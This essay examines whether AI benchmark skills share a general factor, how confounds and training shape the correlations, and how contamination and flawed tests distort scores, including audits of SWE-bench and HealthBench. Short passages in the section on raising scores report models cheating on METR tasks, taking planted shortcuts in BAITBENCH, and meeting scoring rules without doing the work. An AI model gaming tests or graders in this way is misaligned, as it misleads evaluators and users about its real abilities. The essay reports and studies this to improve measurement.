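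Three of the four AI studies report nearly the same result. The exception is the oldest and smallest study, and the only one with several tests of plain next-word prediction, the skill on which instruction-tuned models did worse.

### Are skills more tightly linked in models?

At first sight they are, since 0.73 is well above 0.45 to 0.50. But part of the gap comes from the tests.

Models don't get tired as people do, so AI researchers can use very long tests. The tests in Ilić and Gignac's study had a median of 300 items and a median reliability of 0.97. The manual for a standard adult intelligence test reports an average reliability of 0.88 for its subtests, though Ilić and Gignac think 0.75 to 0.80 is more realistic. They also point out that their battery was narrow, with no tests of spatial ability, memory or speed. In people, the verbal subtests of an intelligence test correlate with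 each other at 0.55 to 0.60, which is higher than the correlation across a full range of subtests.

Ilić and Gignac consider these two points separately and conclude that neither is enough to explain the difference. The two together might explain it. Correcting the human verbal correlations of 0.55 to 0.60 for unreliability raises them to somewhere between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on which reliability estimate we use. The same correction raises the models' average correlation from 0.73 to about 0.75. On this rough calculation, the evidence that skills are more tightly linked in models than in people is weak.

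How strongly test scores correlate also depends on the choice of test-takers. Suppose each score is the sum of a general level and a part specific to that test, and both parts vary equally. Two tests then correlate at 0.5. If the general level is twice as spread out in a second sample, its variance is four times as large and the correlation rises to 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8, although neither the tests nor any test-taker's abilities have changed.

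Samples of AI models are often spread out in this way. Epoch AI notes that METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any benchmark would put those two in the same order. The reading benchmark Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so it can disagree more with other benchmarks. Differences in model size, which correlated at 0.54 with Ilić and Gignac's general factor, can spread out a sample as differences in release date do.

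Some of the correlations also rest on very few models. Epoch AI required only that each pair of benchmarks have at least five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median over many pairs is steadier, but the figure for any one pair is not reliable on its own.

Ilić and Gignac's sample of 591 models is much larger, but the models are probably not all independent. In the final round of pruning, Ilić and Gignac removed models that had similar names and the same number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. This could miss fine-tunes of the same base model that have different names. The median model had 7.24 billion parameters, the same size as Mistral 7B, a popular base model, so many of the models may well be derived from it.

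### What the general factor leaves out

A factor with 75% of the variance leaves 25%, and some of that is more than noise.

After finding the first principal component, an analyst can look for the next one, which must be uncorrelated with the first. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes doing this with the benchmark scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component explained about half the variance and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. That share is lower than the pairwise correlations would suggest, but the analysis used a different selection of benchmarks and filled in missing scores with estimates from similar models.

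The second component had positive weights on tasks in which a model acts by itself over many steps, such as operating a computer or building a factory in the video game *Factorio*. It had negative weights on understanding videos, predicting from a picture where a ball will fall, and FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The opposite signs mean that between two models with the same general capability, the one that is better at computer tasks tends to be worse at mathematics, though it can still be good at it.

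When Epoch AI's analyst ranked the models by this component, the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the bottom five were all from OpenAI, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". It is only slightly larger than random data would produce, so it could be a fluke. But it matches Anthropic's reputation for focusing on coding and on tasks that a model carries out by itself.

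A model's score on an unusual test may have little relation to the general factor. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test-taker sees a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing and works out the missing pattern. Psychologists regard it as a good test of reasoning about new problems, the broad ability most closely tied to the general factor in people. Haznitrama and colleagues gave a version with images to ten models, and the scores correlated at 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. For the six models that also had results on ARC-AGI 2, another set of visual puzzles, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.87.

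With ten models, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value between about −0.6 and 0.7, so this is a hint at most. The models were also generally worse with images than with text, and a model that misreads the picture will fail the puzzle however well it reasons. Still, a general factor is general only across the tests that went into it. Haznitrama and colleagues' ten benchmarks all came from one leaderboard, whose owners presumably picked them because developers and customers care about them.

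### Mathematics and physics in current models

The closest thing to a correlation between mathematics and physics comes from the loadings in Haznitrama and colleagues' study, which are 0.870 for AIME 2025 and 0.943 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. If the single factor accounts for everything the two benchmarks share, they correlate at 0.870 × 0.943 = 0.82. This uncorrected figure is probably somewhat higher than uncorrected correlations between mathematics and science in schoolchildren.

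GPQA is only a proxy for physics, because it also covers chemistry and biology. If each subject had the same number of questions, a model that scored 80% in all three would get the same total as one that scored 90% in chemistry and biology and 60% in physics. Some of the 0.82 may therefore come from chemistry. GPQA is also a multiple-choice test, and specialised knowledge matters a lot on it. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* gives an accuracy on GPQA of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts with access to the web. A model can have that knowledge without being able to do research in physics.

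Mathematics isn't one uniform skill in these data either. Five of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests are on mathematics. The published correlations among these five average 0.64, while their correlations with a composite of health and medicine questions average 0.72. We would expect the reverse if the mathematics tests measured a distinct mathematical ability. Some of them were short and therefore less reliable, but the pattern remains after correcting for this, with averages of 0.75 and 0.79. The lowest of all 66 correlations, 0.35, is between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics section of MMLU.

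Cronbach and Meehl would have counted this against the tests, because a measure of a construct should agree best with other measures of the same construct. But the models were small by today's standards, and on three of the five mathematics tests they averaged 31 to 33%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It is hard to tell how test-takers' skills are organised when most of them score close to chance, and stronger models might show a clearer separation between skills.

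Separate benchmarks test current models on research-level mathematics and physics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a mathematics benchmark. More than 50 physicists wrote CritPt, a physics benchmark. According to Epoch AI, it contains 71 challenges modelled on projects a new researcher might start with. All the problems are unpublished, so they cannot have been in models' training data, and the answers are numbers, formulas or code that are hard to guess.

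Scores on CritPt have risen quickly. In September 2025, the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark was 4%, for GPT-5 without tools. The Decoder later reported 9.1% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. By November 2026, the top score at Artificial Analysis was 35.7%, for Claude Fable 5.2.

The scores of 98% and 35.7% don't show that AI is far better at mathematics than at physics. They belong to two different models, and the first is the developer's own figure. Artificial Analysis also runs the original CritPt without letting models use tools such as a program for running code, and in the 2025 paper such tools raised the best score from 4% to about 10%. Most importantly, each score depends on how hard its problems are, and nobody has shown that a CritPt challenge is as hard for a physicist as a Tier 4 problem is for a mathematician.

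A gap between two averages also doesn't show how strongly the scores correlate. If every model scored 60 points lower in physics than in mathematics, the correlation would be 1. To measure the correlation, evaluators would have to give both tests to the same models under the same conditions, and preferably to models of similar age and size. They would also need a harder mathematics test, because once the best models all score close to 100%, the differences between them are mostly noise and can't correlate strongly with scores on any other test.

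### One ability or many

If the correlation between mathematics and science scores in models is about 0.82, mathematics scores account for two thirds of the variation in science scores. Predictions of a model's science score from its mathematics score would still typically be off by more than half a standard deviation, so they would be good enough for a rough forecast but not for choosing between two similar models.

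Whether the forecast will hold for the next model depends on why the skills go together. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want models that are good at many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, so the correlations can't show which one is real. The essay treats the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's models got better at coding without also becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics.

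Ilić and Gignac call their general factor "general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence" because it might reflect achievement more than intelligence. An intelligence test should present new problems, but a language model may have learned the relevant material in training. It could then do well on many different tests, just as a student who has studied hard for every subject will do well in all of them.

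Epoch AI's essay suggests testing models on something unusual that they cannot have practised and checking whether the results still follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models have practised. Researchers also tend to publicise benchmarks on which the best models fail, which would make the general factor look weaker than it is.

The difference between the two worlds matters most when a developer has put unusual effort into one subject. If a company trains a model intensively on mathematics, the model should also get better at physics in the deep world. In the contingent world it may not, and an evaluator who relied on the correlation of 0.82 among earlier models, whose developers worked on both subjects, would then overestimate the model's ability in physics.

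## Why AI skills correlate and how training can separate them

The correlation of about 0.82 between mathematics and science scores has at least five possible explanations. Models may apply a general reasoning skill to both subjects. They may have learned both from the same text, since developers train on overlapping collections of web pages and books. Larger models may be better at everything, and so may newer ones. Many models in a sample may also be derived from the same few base models, so that analysts count the strengths of those base models hundreds of times.

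These explanations can all be true at once. For example, size could improve a shared mechanism, which would then improve both subjects. Similarly, in a school with pupils of all ages, vocabulary and arithmetic scores correlate strongly because older pupils do better at both. The correlation reflects a real difference in knowledge, but it won't help a teacher much in guessing whether a nine-year-old who is ahead of her classmates in arithmetic is also ahead in vocabulary.

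### Release date

Suppose two benchmarks have nothing in common except that newer models do better on both. If the trend's variance is four times that of each benchmark's own noise, the scores correlate at 0.8, just as they do when models vary widely in general level. The first principal component of five such benchmarks would account for 84% of the variance, even though the skills are otherwise unrelated.

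In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tried to remove this effect. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the scores were missing. His main analysis therefore covers the 19 models with results on all of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model scored above or below the line. All ten pairwise correlations were still positive, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance.

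So the correlations are not just an effect of date, but date is a large part of them. If a straight trend explains shares R₁² and R₂² of the variance in two rising benchmarks, their correlation splits into two parts:

r = √(R₁²R₂²) + r′ × √((1 − R₁²)(1 − R₂²))

After removing the trend, the correlation r′ between MATH and GPQA is 0.86. The trend explained 72% of the variance in GPQA, the highest share of the five benchmarks, and at least 47% in MATH. Date therefore contributes between 0.58 and 0.72 to the raw correlation, and everything else between 0.24 and 0.33.

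A straight-line trend also removes too little of the effect of date if progress is uneven, and Krakauer himself finds that progress sped up around the middle of 2024. Some of the 77% may therefore still reflect the effect of date.

### Model size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested how much of the correlation between tasks could be explained by model size. The data covered 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and their scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the harder BIG-Bench tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each score from the model's number of parameters, using an S-shaped curve, and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average fell to 0.48, so most of the correlation remained. Some of the remainder may still be due to scale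 in a broader sense, because the number of parameters doesn't measure how much text a model was trained on.

Kearns ran a factor analysis on the same scores and draws a stronger conclusion, that the dominant factor is a stand-in for model size. He thinks the same of Ilić and Gignac's general factor. In an ordinary analysis, the dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks share, and size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. In his own "structured capabilities model", size influences several capabilities, which influence the scores through an S-shaped curve. No single factor dominates in this model, and the three largest account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

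The model only partly separates size from capability, since size still explains between 38% and 55% of the differences on each of the three factors. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and it produced nearly the same factors (41%, 37% and 14%). The curve therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference.

He also hid one task at a time, estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18, and predicted how the best fifth of models would do on the hidden task. The average squared error was 1.16 for his method and 1.47 for an older method that uses principal components. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. Predictions from size alone did much worse, with an error of 3.56, so the estimated capabilities must reflect more than size.

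### Families, contributors and post-training

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the leaderboard Kearns used, so its results are not an independent check on his. It compared six structures that might underlie the models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. In the table, misfit is the gap between the correlations a structure implies and those in the data. Prediction is the probability that the structure ranks a correct answer not used to fit it above a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

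| Structure | What it assumes | Misfit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One ability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | A single ability behind all answers | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | A general ability that acts through six benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | Six abilities that can correlate freely | 0.05 | 0.73 |
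| Bifactor | A general ability plus six unrelated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the benchmark abilities can correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The last structure fits best but predicts badly, which is a sign of overfitting. Independent factors predict well because a model's answer to one mathematics question can be predicted from its answers to others, but they cannot explain why the benchmarks correlate. Hardy and colleagues chose the bifactor structure, which both fits and predicts well. They point out that in human data this structure tends to exaggerate the general factor, and nobody has checked whether it does so for language models. When they assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures could still fit well. Benchmark names are therefore a poor guide to what questions have in common beyond the general factor.

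They also divided the variation in scores among its sources. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43%, but these don't affect how models rank. Who uploaded the model accounted for about 9%, more than its architecture (4%) and type of post-training (2%) combined. The uploader's identity is a proxy for things the leaderboard doesn't record, such as the training data and recipe.

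Many entries are fine-tunes or mergers of a few base models, so a correlation that arose by chance among those few could look certain across 4,000 entries. Hardy and colleagues allow for similarities between models from the same contributor, but not between models that different contributors fine-tuned from the same base model.

Their final analysis estimates how model size and post-training relate to the general factor and to what is specific to each benchmark. The numbers in brackets run from 0 to 1 and show how stable each estimate was when the researchers repeated the analysis with other questions.

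| Ability | Ten times more parameters | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| General factor | +1.05 (0.97) | −0.22 (0.86) |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge in many subjects) | +0.52 (0.57) | +0.08 (0.19) |
| MATH, hardest level | +0.13 (0.18) | +0.29 (0.86) |
| GPQA (science) | +0.07 (0.20) | −0.66 (0.44) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | −0.05 (0.05) | −0.03 (0.05) |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −0.08 (0.39) | +1.82 (0.99) |
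| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | +0.04 (0.07) | −1.03 (0.47) |

Model size correlates with the general factor and, less strongly, with knowledge, but has little relation to any other particular skill. Post-training, by contrast, is associated with differences in particular skills. Instruction-tuned models are much better at following instructions than expected for their general level, and worse at MuSR. They are also somewhat better at mathematics and worse at science, the two subjects in our running example. The science estimate is unstable, and whoever uploaded each model supplied its label. Hardy and colleagues warn against interpreting any of these figures as causal.

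### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose while developers all built larger versions of the same kind of model, and fell when they began to specialise. He divided the models by release date and calculated the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval) in each period.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
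|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024, with reasoning models | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to show a decline. He still thinks the earlier fall is real, because release date can hardly explain differences between models released within six months of one another.

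They can differ in how spread out they are, though. At a correlation of 0.90, the general level has nine times the variance of what is specific to each test. If only the standard deviation of the general level changed, a 45% drop would lower the correlation to 0.73, and a 71% drop would lower it to 0.43. The general level probably did become less spread out. On Krakauer's scale from 0 to 100, the second period includes both Llama 2 70B Chat at 0 and GPT-4 at 58, while o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, from the last period, are both at 100. Average scores on the five main benchmarks also rose from 59% to 80% between the second and third periods, which left the better models less room to differ. Specialisation may have contributed, but the shares would have fallen without it.

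Krakauer's own check also does not support a second factor. He compared the components with those from shuffled data, and only the first was larger than chance would produce in any period with enough models to test.

### The case for trade-offs

Krakauer also claims that skills compete once the general factor is accounted for, so that improving one weakens another. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations were negative and their average was −0.24.

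But simple arithmetic would produce that average. All five benchmarks have almost the same weight on the first component (0.44 to 0.46), so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average from its five standardised scores. What remains must add up to zero for every model. If a model is above its average on one test, it has to be below it on others. A sum that is always zero has no variance, so if each remainder has variance v and each pair has covariance c,

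5v + 20c = 0, and therefore c ÷ v = −1/4

Five columns of random numbers would give about the same result after the same subtraction. With K tests, the subtraction forces the average correlation to −1/(K − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests. Krakauer's −0.24 is therefore about what we should expect if there are no trade-offs.

The correlations still vary widely around that average. MATH and GPQA correlate at +0.59 after the subtraction, and GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53, while GSM8K and GPQA correlate at −0.80. These are large departures from −0.25, even for a sample of 19 models. The same groups appear when Krakauer removes only the date trend, which doesn't force any correlation to be negative. MATH and GPQA then correlate at +0.86, GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.90, and GSM8K and GPQA at +0.47. Since the last figure is positive, models that are better at science for their date also tend to be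 better at school arithmetic, though this link is weaker than the other two.

Even these groups may reflect difficulty more than subject. For most of these models, MATH and GPQA were hard, while GSM8K and HumanEval were easy. As models improve, scores on easy tests rise early and level off, and scores on hard tests rise late. Scores on two hard tests will therefore correlate better with each other than with scores on an easy test, whatever the subjects. Kearns's three main factors seem to follow the same pattern, since each begins to rise at a larger model size than the one before.

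Krakauer also reports that the correlation between MATH and GPQA, after removing the general factor, fell from +0.92 in the second period to +0.13 in the third. Each figure comes from only seven models. If we treat them as ordinary correlations, their 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.54 to 0.99 and −0.69 to 0.80, which overlap. The first figure also applies only to the small part of the variance that the general factor did not explain. Reasoning models cannot have caused the drop, because the third period ends as they arrive.

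An analyst can avoid the arithmetic problem by estimating general ability from other tests. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) did this in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* for 51 models and 12 benchmarks of spatial and robotic tasks. They estimated the general factor from nine benchmarks of other skills, such as reading documents and answering science questions. Removing this factor reduced the average size of the correlations from 0.49 to 0.25. Some correlations hardly changed. For example, the correlation between two tests in which a model points to a place in an image fell only from 0.86 to 0.80, as expected if both measure the same specific skill.

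Navasardyan and Davtyan found one possible trade-off, between understanding space in videos and comparing several images. The correlation went from 0.00 to −0.36. But this was one of 66 pairs, and about three of 66 unrelated pairs would pass the usual significance test by chance.

### Where rewards are cheap

The way developers now train models is a more direct reason to expect skills to separate. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempts more likely. This method needs an enormous number of scores.

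If a model attempts each of 10,000 problems 16 times, the developer has 160,000 attempts to mark in a single pass. In mathematics a program can compare the final answer with the known one, and in coding it can run the model's code against a set of tests, so marking takes almost no human time. An expert who spent five minutes on each attempt would need more than 13,000 hours. Developers can replace the expert with a second model trained on people's judgements, but the first model may then learn to get high scores from the second without doing the task well.

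Developers can therefore give far more of this training in mathematics and code than in law or history. Physics is in between. A program can check a numerical answer to a textbook problem if it allows for units and rounding, but it cannot easily judge whether a student chose a sensible approximation or designed a good experiment. Physicists designed CritPt so that its answers are easy to check, but this moved the work from marking answers to writing questions.

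Most of the correlations above were measured before this kind of training became widespread. The Open LLM Leaderboard closed in March 2025, partly because its tests no longer suited the new reasoning models. Its data show clearly what happens when developers make models larger and tune them to follow instructions, but they are a poor guide to a model trained heavily on automatically marked mathematics.

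### Does training in mathematics improve other subjects?

To find out whether training a model in one skill improves its others, researchers have to change that training and keep everything else the same. Huan and colleagues did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They first compared more than 20 published models that developers had tuned for reasoning. In most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains did not extend to other areas. These models differed in many ways, so the researchers also trained versions of a single model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone.

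Versions trained by reinforcement learning generalised well to other areas, while versions trained to imitate worked solutions often lost abilities outside mathematics. Imitation also changed the models' internal representations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did, which may be why they lost those abilities. Both kinds were trained on mathematics, so an evaluator can't tell them apart from a high mathematics score alone.

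Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, used reinforcement learning to train models on checkable problems from six areas. The models improved readily at mathematics, code and science when trained in other areas, but to improve at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, they needed training in those areas. The researchers connect this difference with pretraining, where models see far more mathematics, code and science than material from the other three areas.

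This is some evidence for both a shared mechanism and shared text. Practice in mathematics seems to help a model use what it has already read about science, but it cannot supply facts that the model never learned. If so, this practice should help more with textbook physics than with a specialised problem that few people have written about. Both studies treat science as one field, so they don't show how large the effect is for physics alone.

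### Inferring physics from mathematics

Suppose that extra training raises a model's mathematics score by d and its physics score by t × d, both measured in standard deviations across models. With a correlation of 0.82, an evaluator who sees only the mathematics score will expect physics to rise by 0.82 × d, which overestimates the rise by (0.82 − t) × d. If the training adds two standard deviations in mathematics and half of one in physics, t is 0.25 and the estimate is 1.1 standard deviations too high. If the model learned by imitation and got worse at physics, t is negative and the error is larger.

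A model's mathematics score can therefore be used to roughly estimate its physics skill if the model is similar in date, size and training to those used to measure the correlation, and if the physics questions have definite answers. The estimate is unreliable if the developer concentrated on mathematics, unless someone has measured how much that training improved physics in the same model or a closely related one.

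Evaluators usually don't need to infer a model's physics ability from its mathematics score, because they can test physics directly. If models' physics scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a prediction from mathematics will typically be off by 8 or 9 points, even when the correlation of 0.82 holds. A model that can answer 60% of a large pool of physics questions will typically score within about 5 points of that on a random hundred of them, whatever its developer trained it on.

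## What a score means when the model was trained towards the test

A model's score on a hundred random physics questions is a fair estimate of its physics ability only if the model has no special advantage on those questions. Developers have reasons to give it one. They announce new models with tables of benchmark scores, which customers compare, and the EU's AI Act names benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025, *Measurement to Meaning*). Developers can raise a score by improving the skill behind it, but there are often easier ways.

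### Four ways to raise a score

Contamination often happens by accident, because developers collect training text from the same public websites where researchers publish test items. Suppose a model would solve 60% of a benchmark's items without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a quarter of all the items. Its score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 70%. A better model that would have solved 90%, and has memorised the same share, scores 92.5%, so contamination shrinks the gap between the two from 30 points to 22.5.

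Developers can search their training data for test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. A search for identical passages alone will miss paraphrased items, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out.

A developer can also train on near copies of the test without using a single test item. This is easiest in mathematics and code, where programs can mark the answers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much it matters. They took 56 base models, whose developers reported no fine-tuning, and fitted this equation to their scores:

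score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

C is pretraining compute, and r is the score from guessing. Scores start to rise above r when log C reaches c, and α is how fast they rise from there. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead over older models with the same compute. The lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave all the models the same extra training, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks to prepare them for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems to prepare them for GSM8K. The older models gained far more, and the newer models' lead disappeared. The original lead is unlikely to have come from memorising MMLU items, because newer models showed a similar lead on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, only after the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's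 multiple-choice format.

Choosing a model by its test score can inflate that score, even without any training on the test. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each of which would solve 75% of all problems of some kind. On a benchmark with 500 of these problems, a version's score will typically be off by 1.9 points through luck. If each version's luck is independent of the others', the best of the 20 will score about 78.6% on average. Versions of one model tend to fail the same problems, so the real inflation is smaller, but it grows with every version the developer tries. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 and Gemma chose their mix of pretraining data partly by its effect on benchmark results.

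A model can satisfy the scoring rule without doing the task. If the scoring program checks only half of a task's requirements, a solution that meets only those requirements will pass. METR has caught models cheating in its time-horizon tasks, and *BAITBENCH* plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks to measure how often models take them.

### Why coaching does less harm in people

People prepare for tests too, and companies sell them courses. In a 2009 research review for the National Association for College Admission Counseling, Derek Briggs estimated that coaching raised SAT scores by an average of about 30 points on the combined mathematics and reading scale, which then ran from 400 to 1600. That is roughly a seventh of the standard deviation of students' scores, too little to make a weak candidate look like a strong one.

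Students have limited time and imperfect memories, and they take an exam they have not seen. Once they know the format, they usually do best to spend their remaining time studying the subject. A few questions on fractions can represent the whole topic because no student can practise every kind of question that might come up.

A model can practise on far more problems than a person can. A person who spent five minutes on each of the 600,000 mathematics problems in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiment would need about 25 years of full-time work. The models trained on all of them three times, using a tiny fraction of the compute needed for pretraining.

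### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each problem is a fault that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and a programmer later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. It passes if its fix succeeds on hidden tests and breaks nothing that worked before. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 of the problems, three to a problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress in coding.

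In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark. OpenAI picked 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

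In 49 problems, the hidden tests were too strict. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In 26 problems, the tests covered things the description left out. For example, one description mentions a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also require fixes for two others. The other seven problems had various defects.

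The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, which are the most likely to be flawed. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit 362 of the benchmark's problems. If nobody could solve the 82 without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that.

Some models evidently knew details that the problem descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. The tests for one of these problems require a parameter called "edit_only" that the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered this parameter from a later version of the software.

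OpenAI then tested for such memorization systematically. It gave GPT-5 the problems, the fixes and the tests, and had it question three other models over 15 turns, trying different ways to make them recall details. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly after seeing a short piece of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function involved in another fix and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a problem's description and fix, including line numbers, from only the problem's ID.

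This is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems in training, but much weaker evidence of how much that exposure affected their scores. OpenAI gives examples but doesn't say how many problems each model could recall, and a model that recites a fix under persistent questioning may not recall it while working on the problem. OpenAI also claims that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it, but establishing that would require comparing similar models with and without the exposure.

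### The replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where its questioning had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It withdrew this advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter marked 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspect. OpenAI's AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of these broken (27.4% of the 731). Software engineers, five for each task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The true share could be higher, because the engineers reviewed only the marked tasks.

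The best score on SWE-bench Pro was nevertheless 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If the engineers are right, only 482 tasks (65.9%) are sound, so the best model must have passed at least a hundred broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. But the engineers named this as the main flaw in only about 69 tasks, so weak tests probably don't explain all of these passes. The model may also have guessed unstated requirements correctly or remembered them from training, and the score would be the same in either case.

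An independent audit would be useful, because OpenAI was checking its own recommendation, with its own tools, on a benchmark where its models compete with others. Still, the result went against OpenAI's earlier position, so it is hard to dismiss as self-serving.

### What 29 experts found in 445 benchmarks

Few benchmarks get this much scrutiny, and many have weaknesses from the start. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), the review mentioned earlier, Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts assess 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 22% of the benchmarks did not define what they measure. Of the definitions the others gave, 47.8% were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be.

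The choice of items was often haphazard. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the items came from data that happened to be at hand, and in another 27.0% some of them did. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition without calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can handle large numbers.

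Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models, and only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity. These percentages are approximate because pairs of experts who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

The review ends with eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks:

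1. Define what the benchmark measures, and measure its parts separately.
2. Keep other skills out of the score, such as producing answers in a strict format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of tasks.
4. When reusing an older dataset, report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Test for contamination, and hold some items back.
6. Report uncertainty, and use statistical tests to compare models.
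7. Analyse the errors, to see whether models fail for lack of the skill or for some other reason.
8. Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure of what it claims to measure.

OpenAI's study of the 138 problems was an error analysis of this kind, but it came 18 months after the benchmark's release. By then many developers had cited their scores when announcing new models.

### Too much of one thing

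Even a benchmark with sound items and no contamination can mislead if its content is unbalanced. HealthBench is OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations. AI companies now report results on it when they release models, according to *HealthBench-Psych* (2026). *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 conversations about mental health and sorted them by topic.

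| Topic | Share of mental health conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Postpartum depression | 26.8% | 89 |
| Suicidal crisis | 4.5% | 15 |
| Eating disorders | 1.5% | 5 |
| Psychosis | 0.9% | 3 |

If every conversation counts equally, a model that fails all three conversations about psychosis loses less than a tenth of a point on the full benchmark. A developer who trains towards the score can gain about thirty times as much by improving the model's responses on postpartum depression as by improving them on psychosis.

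The models' mental health scores differed from their overall scores by only −0.034 to +0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall score is therefore a reasonable guide to the average mental health conversation in HealthBench, but three conversations are far too few to judge how a model responds to psychosis. The size of the mental health category is also uncertain, since *HealthBench-Psych* reports that clinicians counted 610 such conversations in the same benchmark.

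The imbalance extends beyond HealthBench. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) classified 18,707 consumer questions from six health benchmarks. Of these, 5.5% sought help managing a chronic illness, whereas chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. Fewer than 0.7% concerned self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

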